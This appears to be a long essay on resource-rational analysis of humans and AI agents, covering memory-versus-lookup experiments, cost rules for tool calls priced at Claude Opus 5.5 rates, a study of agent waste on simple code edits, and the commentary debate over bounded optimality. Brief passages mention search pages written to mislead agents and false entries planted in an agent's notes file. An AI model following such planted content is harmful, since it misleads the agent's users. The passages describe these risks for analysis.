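| None | 5.6 | 1.6 s | 2.0 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 1.7 s | 2.4 |
| 0.4 s | 4.5 | 1.9 s | 2.5 |
| 0.8 s | 3.7 | 2.4 s | 2.9 |
| 1.6 s | 3.5 | 3.6 s | 3.1 |
| 3.2 s | 2.9 | 4.6 s | 3.6 |

As looking became slower, students looked less often, studied the pattern for longer and placed more blocks from memory. The wait only delayed the pattern's appearance, so they could have kept copying as before. Another experiment replaced the wait with a button that students had to click, and shrinking the button from 260 pixels wide to 8 cut the number of looks from 5.1 to 3.5.

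Dana Ballard and colleagues had run a similar task earlier and concluded that people prefer to save memory even when this takes longer. Their participants often looked at the pattern twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position, which took about 3 seconds instead of 1.5. Gray and colleagues argue that people save time and have no special preference for saving memory. To test this, they calculated how many blocks a student should try to memorize to finish soonest, using standard estimates of how long it takes to move a mouse, shift attention and recall an item. With no wait, the best plan was to try to memorize two blocks at the first look, for an expected total of 26.4 seconds, compared with 27.9 for all eight. With a wait of 3.2 seconds, trying to memorize all eight was best at 37.6 seconds, and trying to memorize one was worst at 39.7.

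The differences are small, but students' behaviour followed them closely. Gray and colleagues fitted the model's four adjustable settings to the number of blocks placed after the first look, and the model then predicted the number of looks well (r² = 0.97). They could not compare it with a model of the memory-saving account because they knew of no version precise enough to program, so people might still have a mild preference for saving memory.

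A language model should instead look once and copy everything, however long the wait, because the eight blocks stay in its context window after it opens the pattern. Waiting uses no tokens, and ordinary training doesn't penalize it. If a model looked six times when the wait was short but three times when it was long, it would more likely be imitating people than saving resources.

Saving time at each step can also waste time over a whole task. In an earlier experiment, Gray and Wai-Tat Fu had people program a simulated video recorder. One group had to memorize the details of each show first. The others could check the details at any time, one group by glancing at them and the other by moving the mouse and clicking. Those who had memorized the details made the fewest errors, and those who had to click made the most. Both groups that could check the details still relied on half-learned memories,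 which were slightly quicker to use, even though the correct details were five inches away on the screen.

Gilbert and others later found that people err in the opposite direction with reminders. Participants had to remember to move certain numbered circles to a particular edge of the screen, and typically got 50–60% right from memory and 90–100% with reminders. They could earn 10 points per item from memory or fewer with reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of the items averages 5.5 points per item without help, so reminders are worth using at 6 points but not at 5. People chose reminders more often than was best for them. Many underestimated their own memory, but a group that overestimated it still used too many reminders. Paying for performance reduced the excess but didn't remove it, which suggests that people also dislike the mental effort of remembering. Habit also mattered, since participants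 who had been forced to use one method tended to keep using it when they could choose.

### When a lookup is worth its price

The reminder experiment has a simple rule behind it, which applies to any tool. An agent should use the tool when

(p_tool − p_alone) × V > C_tool − C_alone

For each method, with the tool or without it, p is the probability of a right answer and C measures the resources used. V is the value of a right answer, and a wrong answer is worth nothing.

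Anthropic's product page for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic has also listed web search at $10 per 1,000 searches, plus token charges. In the example below, the prices are calculated from these figures, but the probabilities are invented.

| Method | What it uses | Price | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
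| Answer from memory | 100 output tokens | $0.002 | 60% |
| Think first | 2,000 output tokens | $0.040 | 85% |
| Look it up | One search, 2,500 input tokens, 100 output tokens | $0.022 | 95% |

Looking up the answer costs $0.020 more than answering from memory and is right 35 percentage points more often, so it is worthwhile when a right answer is worth more than 0.020/0.35, or about $0.057. Without a search engine, the agent's alternative to memory is thinking, which costs $0.038 more than memory and is right 25 points more often, so it is worthwhile only above about $0.152. For a question worth $0.10, the best choice is therefore to answer from memory if the agent has no search engine and to look up the answer if it has one. Thinking is never best when the search engine is available, because looking up the answer is cheaper and more accurate.

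The threshold depends heavily on how accurate the model's memory is. If memory is right 90% of the time, as it might be for the capital of a large country, the lookup pays only when a right answer is worth more than $0.40. If memory is right 10% of the time, the threshold falls to about $0.024. An agent therefore has to estimate its own accuracy before it can use the rule, and some errors in that estimate cost more than others. Suppose memory is right 60% of the time. An agent that puts the figure at 30% will sometimes search when it shouldn't, losing at most about a cent per question. An agent that puts it at 90% will answer from memory when a right answer is worth $0.39, and lose nearly 12 cents on average. At these prices, an agent unsure of its memory does better to lean towards searching.

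Search results also keep costing money after the agent has used them, because they normally stay in the context window and the model processes them again at each later step. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text it has already processed and saved, so rereading 2,500 tokens over 40 more steps adds $0.02. That doubles the extra cost of the lookup and raises the threshold to about $0.114. An early search in a long task should therefore meet a higher threshold than the same search near the end, unless its result will be useful again.

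A calculator can weaken the case for some arithmetic shortcuts. The rule that checks only the next column for a carry is right about 95% of the time on random sums. Suppose a calculator call uses 100 extra output tokens, which cost $0.002, and always gives the right answer. The call is then worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than $0.04, or more than $0.004 on sums where the rule has to guess. The calculator removes the need for a long series of dependent steps, the kind of computation a single forward pass has least room for. It doesn't give an agent more examples to learn from, so the case for using take-the-best with only five examples is unchanged. A search engine might weaken that case by finding more examples.

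### Rewarding fewer calls

The operator pays these prices, but the model decides when to search, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that a single request may lead to several searches. As with reasoning tokens, the price affects the model's behaviour only if someone includes it in training. One way is to make the length penalty count calls instead of reasoning tokens, with c as the penalty per call. For a single call, this matches the rule if c equals the extra cost divided by V. If a search adds $0.02 and a right answer is worth $0.20, c should be 0.1, and the model should search only if that raises its chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

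Penalising only calls can make things worse, because the model may replace them with something the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose the developer sets c at 0.15 and puts no penalty on reasoning tokens. In the example, a lookup scores 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, while thinking scores 0.85. Training would push the model towards thinking, which costs the operator almost twice as much and is right less often. The penalty is also the same for a calculator call and a web search, although one may cost ten times as much as the other. A developer could avoid both problems by charging every token and call at its actual price.

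Training with a single value of c also treats every answer as equally valuable. A model trained this way would search as readily for a film's release date as for the dose of a medicine, if its memory were equally reliable on both. To do better, it needs information about the stakes, from the user or the wording of the request.

Budgets are a harder problem for agents that work for hours. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents and traces it to how computer systems manage programs. An operating system can limit a program's time and memory, but it can't represent the program's goal or whether continuing is worth the resources. Foster therefore wants an agent's budget to be part of its design. An agent with access to its remaining budget can at least compare the next call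 with other uses of the same money. A cut-off imposed from outside doesn't help it make that comparison.

Companies have reasons to reduce waste even without exact budgets. By Anthropic's own estimate, Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than its predecessor, because its prices are lower and it uses fewer tokens per task. Using fewer tokens does not necessarily mean that the model makes better choices about when to use a tool.

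### Effort on simple tasks

To tell whether an agent uses too many resources, a researcher needs to know how few would have been enough. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) opens with a request to replace one icon on a web page with the kind used beside it. The change takes two lines, but a capable agent may spend several minutes rereading the project before making it.

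They built 121 code-editing tasks of this sort in a simulator, from one-file replacements to changes that affect several connected files. For each task they also wrote an oracle, the cheapest sequence of actions that succeeds. An action's cost counts 1 point per second, 0.02 per token, 0.5 per tool call and 1.5 for each file read in full. They then define waste as

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

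A score of 0 means no waste, and a score of 4 means the agent spent five times as much as it needed to. The table shows the average scores for four policies, which are hand-written programs, not language models.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Cost | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file, then edit | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Search, edit and test in a fixed routine | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29 (solved tasks only) |
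| Search, then read as widely as the results suggest | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| Estimate, execute, expand | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| Oracle | – | 11.7 | 0 |

Yin and Feng devised the "estimate, execute, expand" policy. An agent following it guesses the size of the task from the wording of the request and at most one search, makes the smallest edit likely to work, and tests it. If the test fails, the agent searches more widely and tries again. This resembles Simon's satisficing, with the test as the threshold for accepting an edit.

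The policy that reads everything wastes the most on the easiest tasks. Its waste is 22.1 on one-file edits and 5.4 on the largest ones. Yin and Feng admit that this is partly arithmetic, since the policy reads about the same amount for every task and easy tasks require the least reading. On the largest tasks, their own policy wastes more than the one that reads as widely as its search results suggest (0.73 against 0.42), because it has to correct a low first guess.

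Without its last stage, the option to expand, the policy underuses tools. Its average effort falls from 18.6 to 14.9 points, but it solves only 85.1% of the tasks, failing on 18 whose wording makes them seem small. By the rule for tools, expanding is worth the extra 3.7 points of effort if solving a task is worth more than about 25 points, roughly twice the minimum effort an average task requires.

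Rewording the requests so that the policy's keyword rules no longer worked raised the share of tasks it underestimated from 14.9% to 33.1%, but it still solved every task, and its cost rose by only 8.7%. The value of starting small depends on how reliable the check is. Here the policy could correct its low guesses because the simulated test never passes a faulty edit. An agent writing a report or changing code that has few tests gets no such warning, so a low first guess could produce a bad result.

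Yin and Feng also instructed a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to use three of these approaches while editing an open-source library of ten files. They tested each approach in fifteen runs, three on each of five tasks.

| Instructions | Files opened | Tokens | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 2.0 | 98,600 | 80% |
| Alternate between reasoning and acting | 2.0 | 83,900 | 100% |
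| Estimate, execute, expand | 1.7 | 80,500 | 93% |

GPT-4o opened few files even when the instructions told it to read everything, so the extreme waste in the simulator did not carry over. The new policy used 4% fewer tokens than the ordinary loop of reasoning and acting, but on two of the five tasks it used the most tokens of the three policies. With fifteen runs, a saving that small could easily be chance. Two of the failures, including the new policy's only one, came from the provider's limit on tokens per minute rather than a wrong edit. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may read more or less.

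All three versions used far more tokens than the oracle. Changing the library's version number required 212 tokens of file text, while the agents used between 4,100 and 4,700. Much of this gap probably comes from the instructions and earlier steps, which the model processes again with each call and which the oracle's count omits. A fair minimum for a real agent would include them.

Other systems try to match effort to the task by choosing from a fixed set of options. As Yin and Feng summarize, Ares chooses a level of reasoning for each step and used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success, while BoundaryRouter decides whether a question needs an agent with tools or only a direct answer from a model. Such a router must choose before the work shows how hard the task is. An agent that checks its result and then expands its effort can correct an early mistake, as long as the check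 detects it.

### Notes and first results

A notes file lets an agent keep information that has left its context window, or carry it from one session to the next. The agent has to decide what to write down, how to find it again and whether to believe it.

A note is worth writing if the agent is likely enough to need it. Suppose a note of 200 tokens costs $0.004 to write at Opus 5.5's prices, and reading it back with the surrounding text takes 500 input tokens, or $0.002. Searching the web again would cost $0.020 for the search and the text it returns, so the note saves $0.018 each time the agent needs the fact. Writing the note saves money on average if the chance of needing the fact once more is above about 22%. An agent should therefore write down a setting it will need every day and leave out most of what it reads. Keeping everything also makes the useful notes harder and more expensive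 to find.

In Yin and Feng's largest tasks, a program refers to the same item by two names, so a search for the first name finds two of the places that need changing and misses the third, which uses the other name. An agent that treats the search results as complete will make an edit that breaks the program. People make a similar mistake when they judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, though for the agent, the search command determines what it sees. Following the links between files finds the third place but takes more calls.

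Trusting the first search result is another heuristic that tools make possible. Suppose each page is right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no question, the pages' errors are independent, and reading another page costs $0.01. The agent could read a second page, and a third if the first two disagree, and go with the majority. This raises its accuracy from 90% to 97.2%. The first two pages disagree 18% of the time, so the agent reads an average of 1.18 extra pages, which is worthwhile only when a right answer is worth more than about $0.16. When a right answer is worth less, the agent should stop at the first result, much as the driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel could stop at one sample.

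The calculation changes if pages copy one another. They then agree even when they are wrong, so a second page adds little. It also depends on the ranking, because being first is a good cue when the search engine ranks pages by reliability but a poor one when someone has written a page to reach the top and mislead agents. Foster lists redirection by hostile content among the recurring failures of agents. In terms of ecological rationality, the same heuristic does badly because the environment has changed.

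An agent's own notes can become wrong even without hostile content. Suppose a note has a 95% chance of being right when the agent writes it, and each week 5% of the facts that were still true change. After ten weeks, the note has only about a 57% chance of being right, slightly worse than the 60% for memory in the earlier example. If the agent dated each note, it could trust the recent ones and check the rest.

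*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers secretly changed information that people had stored outside their heads. People rarely noticed, and they often came to remember inserted items as if they had been there from the start. They did have at least some memory of the original to compare with the altered version. A language model's weights usually stay the same between sessions, so the notes file may be the only record of what the agent did last week. If so, a false entry would contradict nothing else the agent has. Software can log every change to the file, but the agent has to use tokens to read the log before it can benefit.

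## Judging whether the analysis has explained anything

A common objection to resource-rational analysis is that an analyst can adjust the cost of thinking until any behaviour looks optimal. Suppose, in a model of anchoring, that a person's first guess is off by 100 and each adjustment removes 20% of the remaining error. The sixth adjustment removes 6.6 units of error and a seventh would remove 5.2, so stopping after six is optimal if each adjustment costs between 5.2 and 6.6 units. If the person had stopped after three, a cost between 10.2 and 12.8 would have made that optimal. An analyst who picks the cost after seeing where people stop can always find one that fits, so the fit is no evidence that people face that cost.

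Lieder and Griffiths's article appeared in a journal with 25 commentaries, followed by a reply. Most commentators liked the method. Their objections concerned how analysts choose costs and algorithms, whether optimality is an assumption or a finding, and whether anything ever optimized the human mind.

### Costs that fit too easily

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that analysts assume a different limit for every topic: short time for decisions, limited storage for memory, and the effort of speaking for language. Without a rule about what may count as a limit, they argue, analysts can too easily tell "just-so" stories. They would use one limit for every topic, the amount of information that can pass from one stage of processing to the next. Someone with a large capacity can recall the details of a picture, while someone with a small one may recall only that it showed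 a boy eating an apple. Engineers already have the mathematics to calculate the best possible performance at a given capacity.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that capacity describes limits on what a mind can represent, but not on how much it can compute with those representations. They also deny that analysts are free to assume anything, because the method requires them to measure the limits they assume or test them afterwards. This defence applies only to studies that do so, and they acknowledge that analysts often have to estimate the limits by fitting a model to behaviour.

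Other commentators point out that "limited" can mean different things even for one resource. Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford distinguish a fixed quantity from one that a person can increase at a rising cost. If the analyst has committed to one of these, an experimenter can find out which applies by raising the stakes. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes add that a cost for mental effort gives the analyst extra freedom unless a theory specifies how much effort each operation takes. Lieder and Griffiths strongly agree.

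One exchange shows how much depends on such settings. Eric Mandelbaum, Chaz Firestone and two colleagues described an illusion that they thought no limit on resources could explain. Box A weighs 250 grams, and boxes B and C weigh 30 grams each. People who lift A alone and then all three together report that A alone felt heavier, although a group can't weigh less than one of its members.

Lieder and Griffiths answer with a Bayesian model in which people estimate an object's volume and density separately and multiply them. Because both estimates are uncertain, each shifts towards a typical value between those of the single box and the stack. If the typical values lie exactly halfway, at a volume of two boxes and a density of 177 grams per box, the result depends on how far each estimate shifts.

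| How far the estimates lean towards the typical value | Box A alone | All three boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Volume halfway, density halfway | 320 g | 350 g |
| Volume four fifths of the way, density one fifth | 424 g | 260 g |

The illusion appears in the second row but not in the first. Lieder and Griffiths write that it follows if people expect larger volumes than the single box and larger densities than the stack, but both rows meet that condition. In the model, the illusion also requires people to be much less sure of volume than of density, and someone would have to measure that. Until then, the reply shows that a Bayesian mind could have the illusion, but not that people have it for this reason.

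### Best among which algorithms?

An algorithm is optimal only among the candidates the analyst considered. Adam Sanborn, Nick Chater and two colleagues illustrate this with errors in probability judgment, which have at least three explanations.

- People average the probabilities of two events when they should combine them properly. If one event has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, averaging gives 0.5 for both happening, which is more than the less likely event has by itself. People make the same error about Linda the bank teller. Averaging is more accurate than the proper rule when the judgments going into it are noisy.
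- People represent beliefs in the way that quantum physics represents the states of particles, which saves storage.
- People judge from a few samples, which saves time.

Each of the three explanations comes with its own argument that the procedure makes good use of limited resources, so researchers can't use the principle of resource rationality to tell which one is right. Sanborn and colleagues conclude that researchers need experiments in which the explanations predict different answers. They favour the sampling explanation, because there is good evidence that people often sample slowly and one item at a time.

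In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths say that the method doesn't require any particular set of operations. They like the sampling account too, and think one could build resource-rational models on quantum probability. With this answer, they concede the point. Calling a heuristic optimal tells us little until we know which alternatives it beat and why the analyst left out the others.

The psychologist Cvetomir Dimov suggests taking the operations from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that researchers have applied to hundreds of tasks, from driving to language learning. An analyst who borrows from ACT-R can't easily change the speed of memory to suit one experiment, because the same speed has to work in the others. Dimov also suggests assuming that people's procedures are optimal and asking which limits would make them so. Lieder and Griffiths approve, since the assumption lets a researcher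 infer the procedure and the limits together. But the researcher can't then cite the same data as evidence that people are optimal. In the anchoring example, that would mean inferring a cost of about 6 from the person's six adjustments and then using those adjustments as evidence that the person stopped at the optimal point.

### A method or a claim about people

The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev accepts resource-rational analysis as a way of searching for explanations, but he objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes suggest that people are close to resource-rational, as when they call people's decision mechanisms "surprisingly resource-rational." He gives three reasons why the method can't establish this. An analyst can usually find assumptions that make behaviour in an experiment look nearly optimal. People fall short of the optimum even in simple laboratory tasks, and doing well there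 would be little evidence that they do well in the far more complicated world outside. The standard in Equation 4 also depends on every environment that a person and the person's ancestors have experienced, and no one can describe all of those.

Rahnev still thinks the analysis is useful, and he gives running as an example. Hardly anyone would try to sprint for 1,000 metres, so people clearly adapt to their limits. Someone who jogs the distance probably doesn't choose exactly the best pace, but we would understand the choice better if we knew how quickly their muscles tire.

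Lieder and Griffiths agree with nearly all of this. They reply that bounded optimality is a device for searching through possible mechanisms, and that even a long run of successes would show only that the device is useful. They had already written in their original article that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are." In the worst outcome they described there, resource rationality turns out to be a template for "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations," which predict behaviour without describing what goes on in the mind.

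This defends the research programme but not any particular explanation. "People anchor because adjusting takes time" is a causal claim, so it needs evidence about the cause. The general principle provides no such evidence, but the bus experiments provide some, because charging people for time and for error changed how far they adjusted.

Some studies find that people miss the optimum. In one common task, people watch moving dots and decide whether more of them are going left or right, earning points for correct answers. They gather more evidence than researchers calculate they should to earn the most points per second. This is encouraging because it shows that the analysis can fail when the experimenter sets the rewards and time limits. An analyst could still call the behavior optimal by adding a dislike of mistakes to the calculation, but that would be a new claim that needs its own test.

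The record of applications may also be one-sided. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus accuse Lieder and Griffiths of listing only favourable cases. Lieder and Griffiths answer that they surveyed applications regardless of their conclusions, including some that found departures from the optimum. They add that researchers may tend to publish the analyses that work and not the others, which they found plausible although they had seen no sign of it.

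### Minds that nobody optimized

Davis and Marcus also doubt that human minds are optimal in any sense that helps explain them. People drive drunk and die taking selfies. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and pilots use checklists because memory is too unreliable when lives are at stake. Most people recognize hundreds of faces from school but can't remember a ten-digit passport number. Memory tricks such as imagining items along a familiar route greatly improve recall, so the usual limits on memory can't come from the brain's hardware alone.

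Lieder and Griffiths reply that a good procedure works best on average and will sometimes fail badly, so individual disasters don't show that it is a bad one. They add that deciding how long to think also takes thought, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too hasty. Both points are sound. They then suggest that memory may be better suited to the problems of our evolutionary past, such as navigation and dealing with other people, than to ten-digit numbers. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it should remain one, because an analyst who can change the assumed environment as well as the assumed computational cost has two ways to make a failure look optimal, and the ancestral environment is harder to measure than the speed of recall.

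The philosophers Julia Haas and Colin Klein argue that evolution often produces traits that are good enough rather than optimal, and builds on what already exists. They also point out that mental processes compete. Remembering a three-digit number and doing simple mental arithmetic are each easy, but doing both at once is difficult. A researcher who studied either task alone would never discover that limit. Lieder and Griffiths welcome analysing several processes together, though they defend starting with one at a time.

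They also concede that adaptation needn't find the best procedure when many procedures do almost equally well. In the block-copying experiment, for example, the best plan was only slightly faster than the worst. It would not be surprising if people had never found the best plan, and it is more surprising that they came so close.

Ma and Woodford ask how a mind could find the best procedure at all when it learns about its environment from limited experience. This is very hard to test in people, because nobody can rerun human evolution with a different environment or a larger brain and see which heuristics appear.

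### Whether machines make a better test

The best reason to think that artificial agents provide a better test of the theory than brains do is that researchers can rerun a neural network's training. Ku and colleagues describe how the methods carry over to artificial agents, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation for any system that processes information. The levels are the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In bird flight, these correspond to the aerodynamic problem, the patterns of flapping and soaring, and the muscles and feathers. Resource-rational analysis starts from the problem and uses the limits of the parts to predict the procedure.

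The problem an agent is solving is easier to specify for a machine than for a person. Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell object that a cash register's programmer decides what it is for, whereas people keep redefining their own problems, so a psychologist has to guess what those problems are. Lieder and Griffiths treat this flexibility as another resource a mind can use. A language model falls between a cash register and a person, because its developers wrote down its training objective but a prompt may give it a problem they never considered.

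At the level of physical parts, researchers can intervene. Neuroscientists can switch chosen neurons on and off with light, mostly in animals, and learn more than they would from a correlation between brain activity and behaviour. In a network whose weights are public, anyone can replace the activity at any point and see whether the answer changes, as the studies of arithmetic did. Researchers can also count every layer and token, and repeat the same question a thousand times without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results.

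A thousand answers from one model are still data from only one participant. The fine-tuning experiment showed that copies differing only in their random seeds can score quite differently on anchoring, so a result from a single copy may be due to chance in its training.

Ku and colleagues describe a test on models that take images as input. It shows the method at its best, because nobody had to adjust a cost to make the results fit. A system that processes many objects in parallel may mix up their features, reporting a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle. These mistakes should be more common when the objects share more colours and shapes, which a researcher can count before running the test. The models' error rates followed this prediction. Like people, the models easily found an object that stood out, but got worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the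 number of other objects grew.

Researchers can use trained networks to test the assumption that learning finds the best procedure. They can build a task with a known optimum, train many copies of a network on it, and count how many reach the optimum. The experiments on shortcuts suggest that some won't, since networks kept relying on an easily learned feature when another predicted better.

This advantage is much smaller with commercial language models. Outsiders seldom know whether each token of reasoning reduced the model's reward during training, counted toward a fixed limit, or only added to the company's bill. They have to infer any constraint on reasoning from the model's behaviour, as psychologists do with people.

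Even when an analyst can measure resource use, the choice of measure matters. Suppose a model can answer a question equally well in three ways. The prices below use the Claude Opus 5.5 rates from the search example. The amount of arithmetic is roughly proportional to the total number of tokens, ignoring the extra attention computation that a long text requires.

| Strategy | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total tokens | Price |
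|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason at length | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | $0.042 |
| Read worked examples, then reason briefly | 3,500 | 600 | 4,100 | $0.026 |
| Read a long document, then answer | 20,000 | 100 | 20,100 | $0.082 |

Reading the document requires the model to write the fewest tokens, long reasoning takes the least arithmetic, and using the worked examples costs the least money. Whichever of these strategies the model uses, an analyst can choose a cost measure that makes it optimal. The objection about flexible costs therefore applies to machines too, even though every number in the table is exact.

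Language models' training data also includes descriptions of the experiments, so they can learn the right answers, as ChatGPT did with the Linda question. The data may even include the theory. If a prompt says that every second of thought loses 30 points and the model adjusts less from its anchor, it could be responding to the penalty or reproducing what was written about anchoring. Human participants rarely know the literature that well.

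Companies also change their models, so a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment may find that the old version is no longer available. The leading companies keep their models' weights private and often hide the reasoning text as well. Training can widen the gap between what a model has learned and what its answers reveal. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 was asked directly whether women are bad at management, it gave a cautious answer that warned against stereotypes. But when asked to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired Julia with "home" and "wedding" and Ben with "office" and "salary".

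When researchers train small networks themselves, those networks are therefore a better test of resource rationality than people are, at least for finding out which strategies a given limit produces. Commercial models compare less favourably with people, because outside researchers may not know a model's limits, whether a single model answers every query, or whether the version has changed. Psychologists can't read a participant's neurons, but they do know that the participant gets tired and has the same single brain from week to week.

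### Five questions for a claim

The objections suggest five questions to ask when someone claims that an agent uses a heuristic because thinking is costly.

1. Did the researchers fix the cost before looking at the behaviour? They can measure it separately or take it from the training reward.
2. Did they compute the best strategy, and from which set of alternatives? An exact answer may be out of reach. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves, under a standard assumption, that no fast method always finds the Bayes-optimal choice unless one action is best whatever the truth is. Researchers may have to settle for a small problem or a published list of candidates.
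3. Did they compare the cost account with a rival that predicts something different?
4. Did they change the cost and see whether the behaviour changed by the predicted amount?
5. Did the same cost predict behaviour in cases that played no part in setting it?

In an invented example, a research team claims that a reasoning model anchors because thinking takes a lot of computation. The team mentions a number 100 units from the truth and asks the model for an estimate. The model writes 300 tokens, and its answer is still off by 26 units in the direction of that number. The team assumes that the model starts from the number and adjusts, that each adjustment takes 50 tokens, and that each removes 20% of the remaining error. On these assumptions, the model made six adjustments, which is the best plan if an adjustment is worth making only when it removes about 6 units of error or more. The team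 concludes that the anchoring is resource-rational.

The penalty of 6 was inferred from the behaviour, so the claim fails the first question. Suppose the developer then releases the training reward, which deducted 0.0001 per reasoning token and 0.01 per unit of error. An adjustment of 50 tokens loses 0.005, the same as half a unit of error. Under this reward, the best plan is 17 adjustments, or 850 tokens, which leaves a lean of about 2 units. The model stopped much earlier than that, so the token penalty does not explain why it stopped.

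Another problem is that the result depends on which strategies the analysis compares. Suppose the team asks the same question without mentioning a number, and the model gets within 5 units of the truth in 100 tokens. Ignoring the number would then save tokens and reduce the error, so anchoring could not be the better strategy, however heavily the analysis weighs token use.

One rival account is that the model uses the number as a hint about the answer. The team can test this by saying in the prompt that the number came from a random wheel. A model that was using the number as a hint should then lean toward it less, while one that merely starts from the number and runs out of time should lean toward it as much as before. If the lean persists, the model may still have copied it from human text, and the team needs to vary the penalty for further computation to rule that out.

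The team could train two copies of the model, one with the original penalty and one with a penalty of 0.001 per token. If the penalty causes the anchoring, the lean should be about 2 units in the first copy and 21 in the second, which should stop after seven adjustments. A lean of 26 units in both copies would mean the penalty isn't the cause. Changing the penalty in training is a better test than stating one in the prompt, because the model can't pass it by recalling what people do.

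Finally, the team could give both copies a different task, such as choosing between job offers, where checking one more detail takes 200 tokens. The copy with the higher penalty should skip any check that adds less than 0.2 to its expected reward, and the other should skip only those that add less than 0.02. If the copies also passed this test, their behavior would be hard to explain without the penalty. If the penalty explained the anchoring but not the job choices, the team would have learned something about how the model estimates numbers, but it could no longer attribute the anchoring to a general penalty on thinking.
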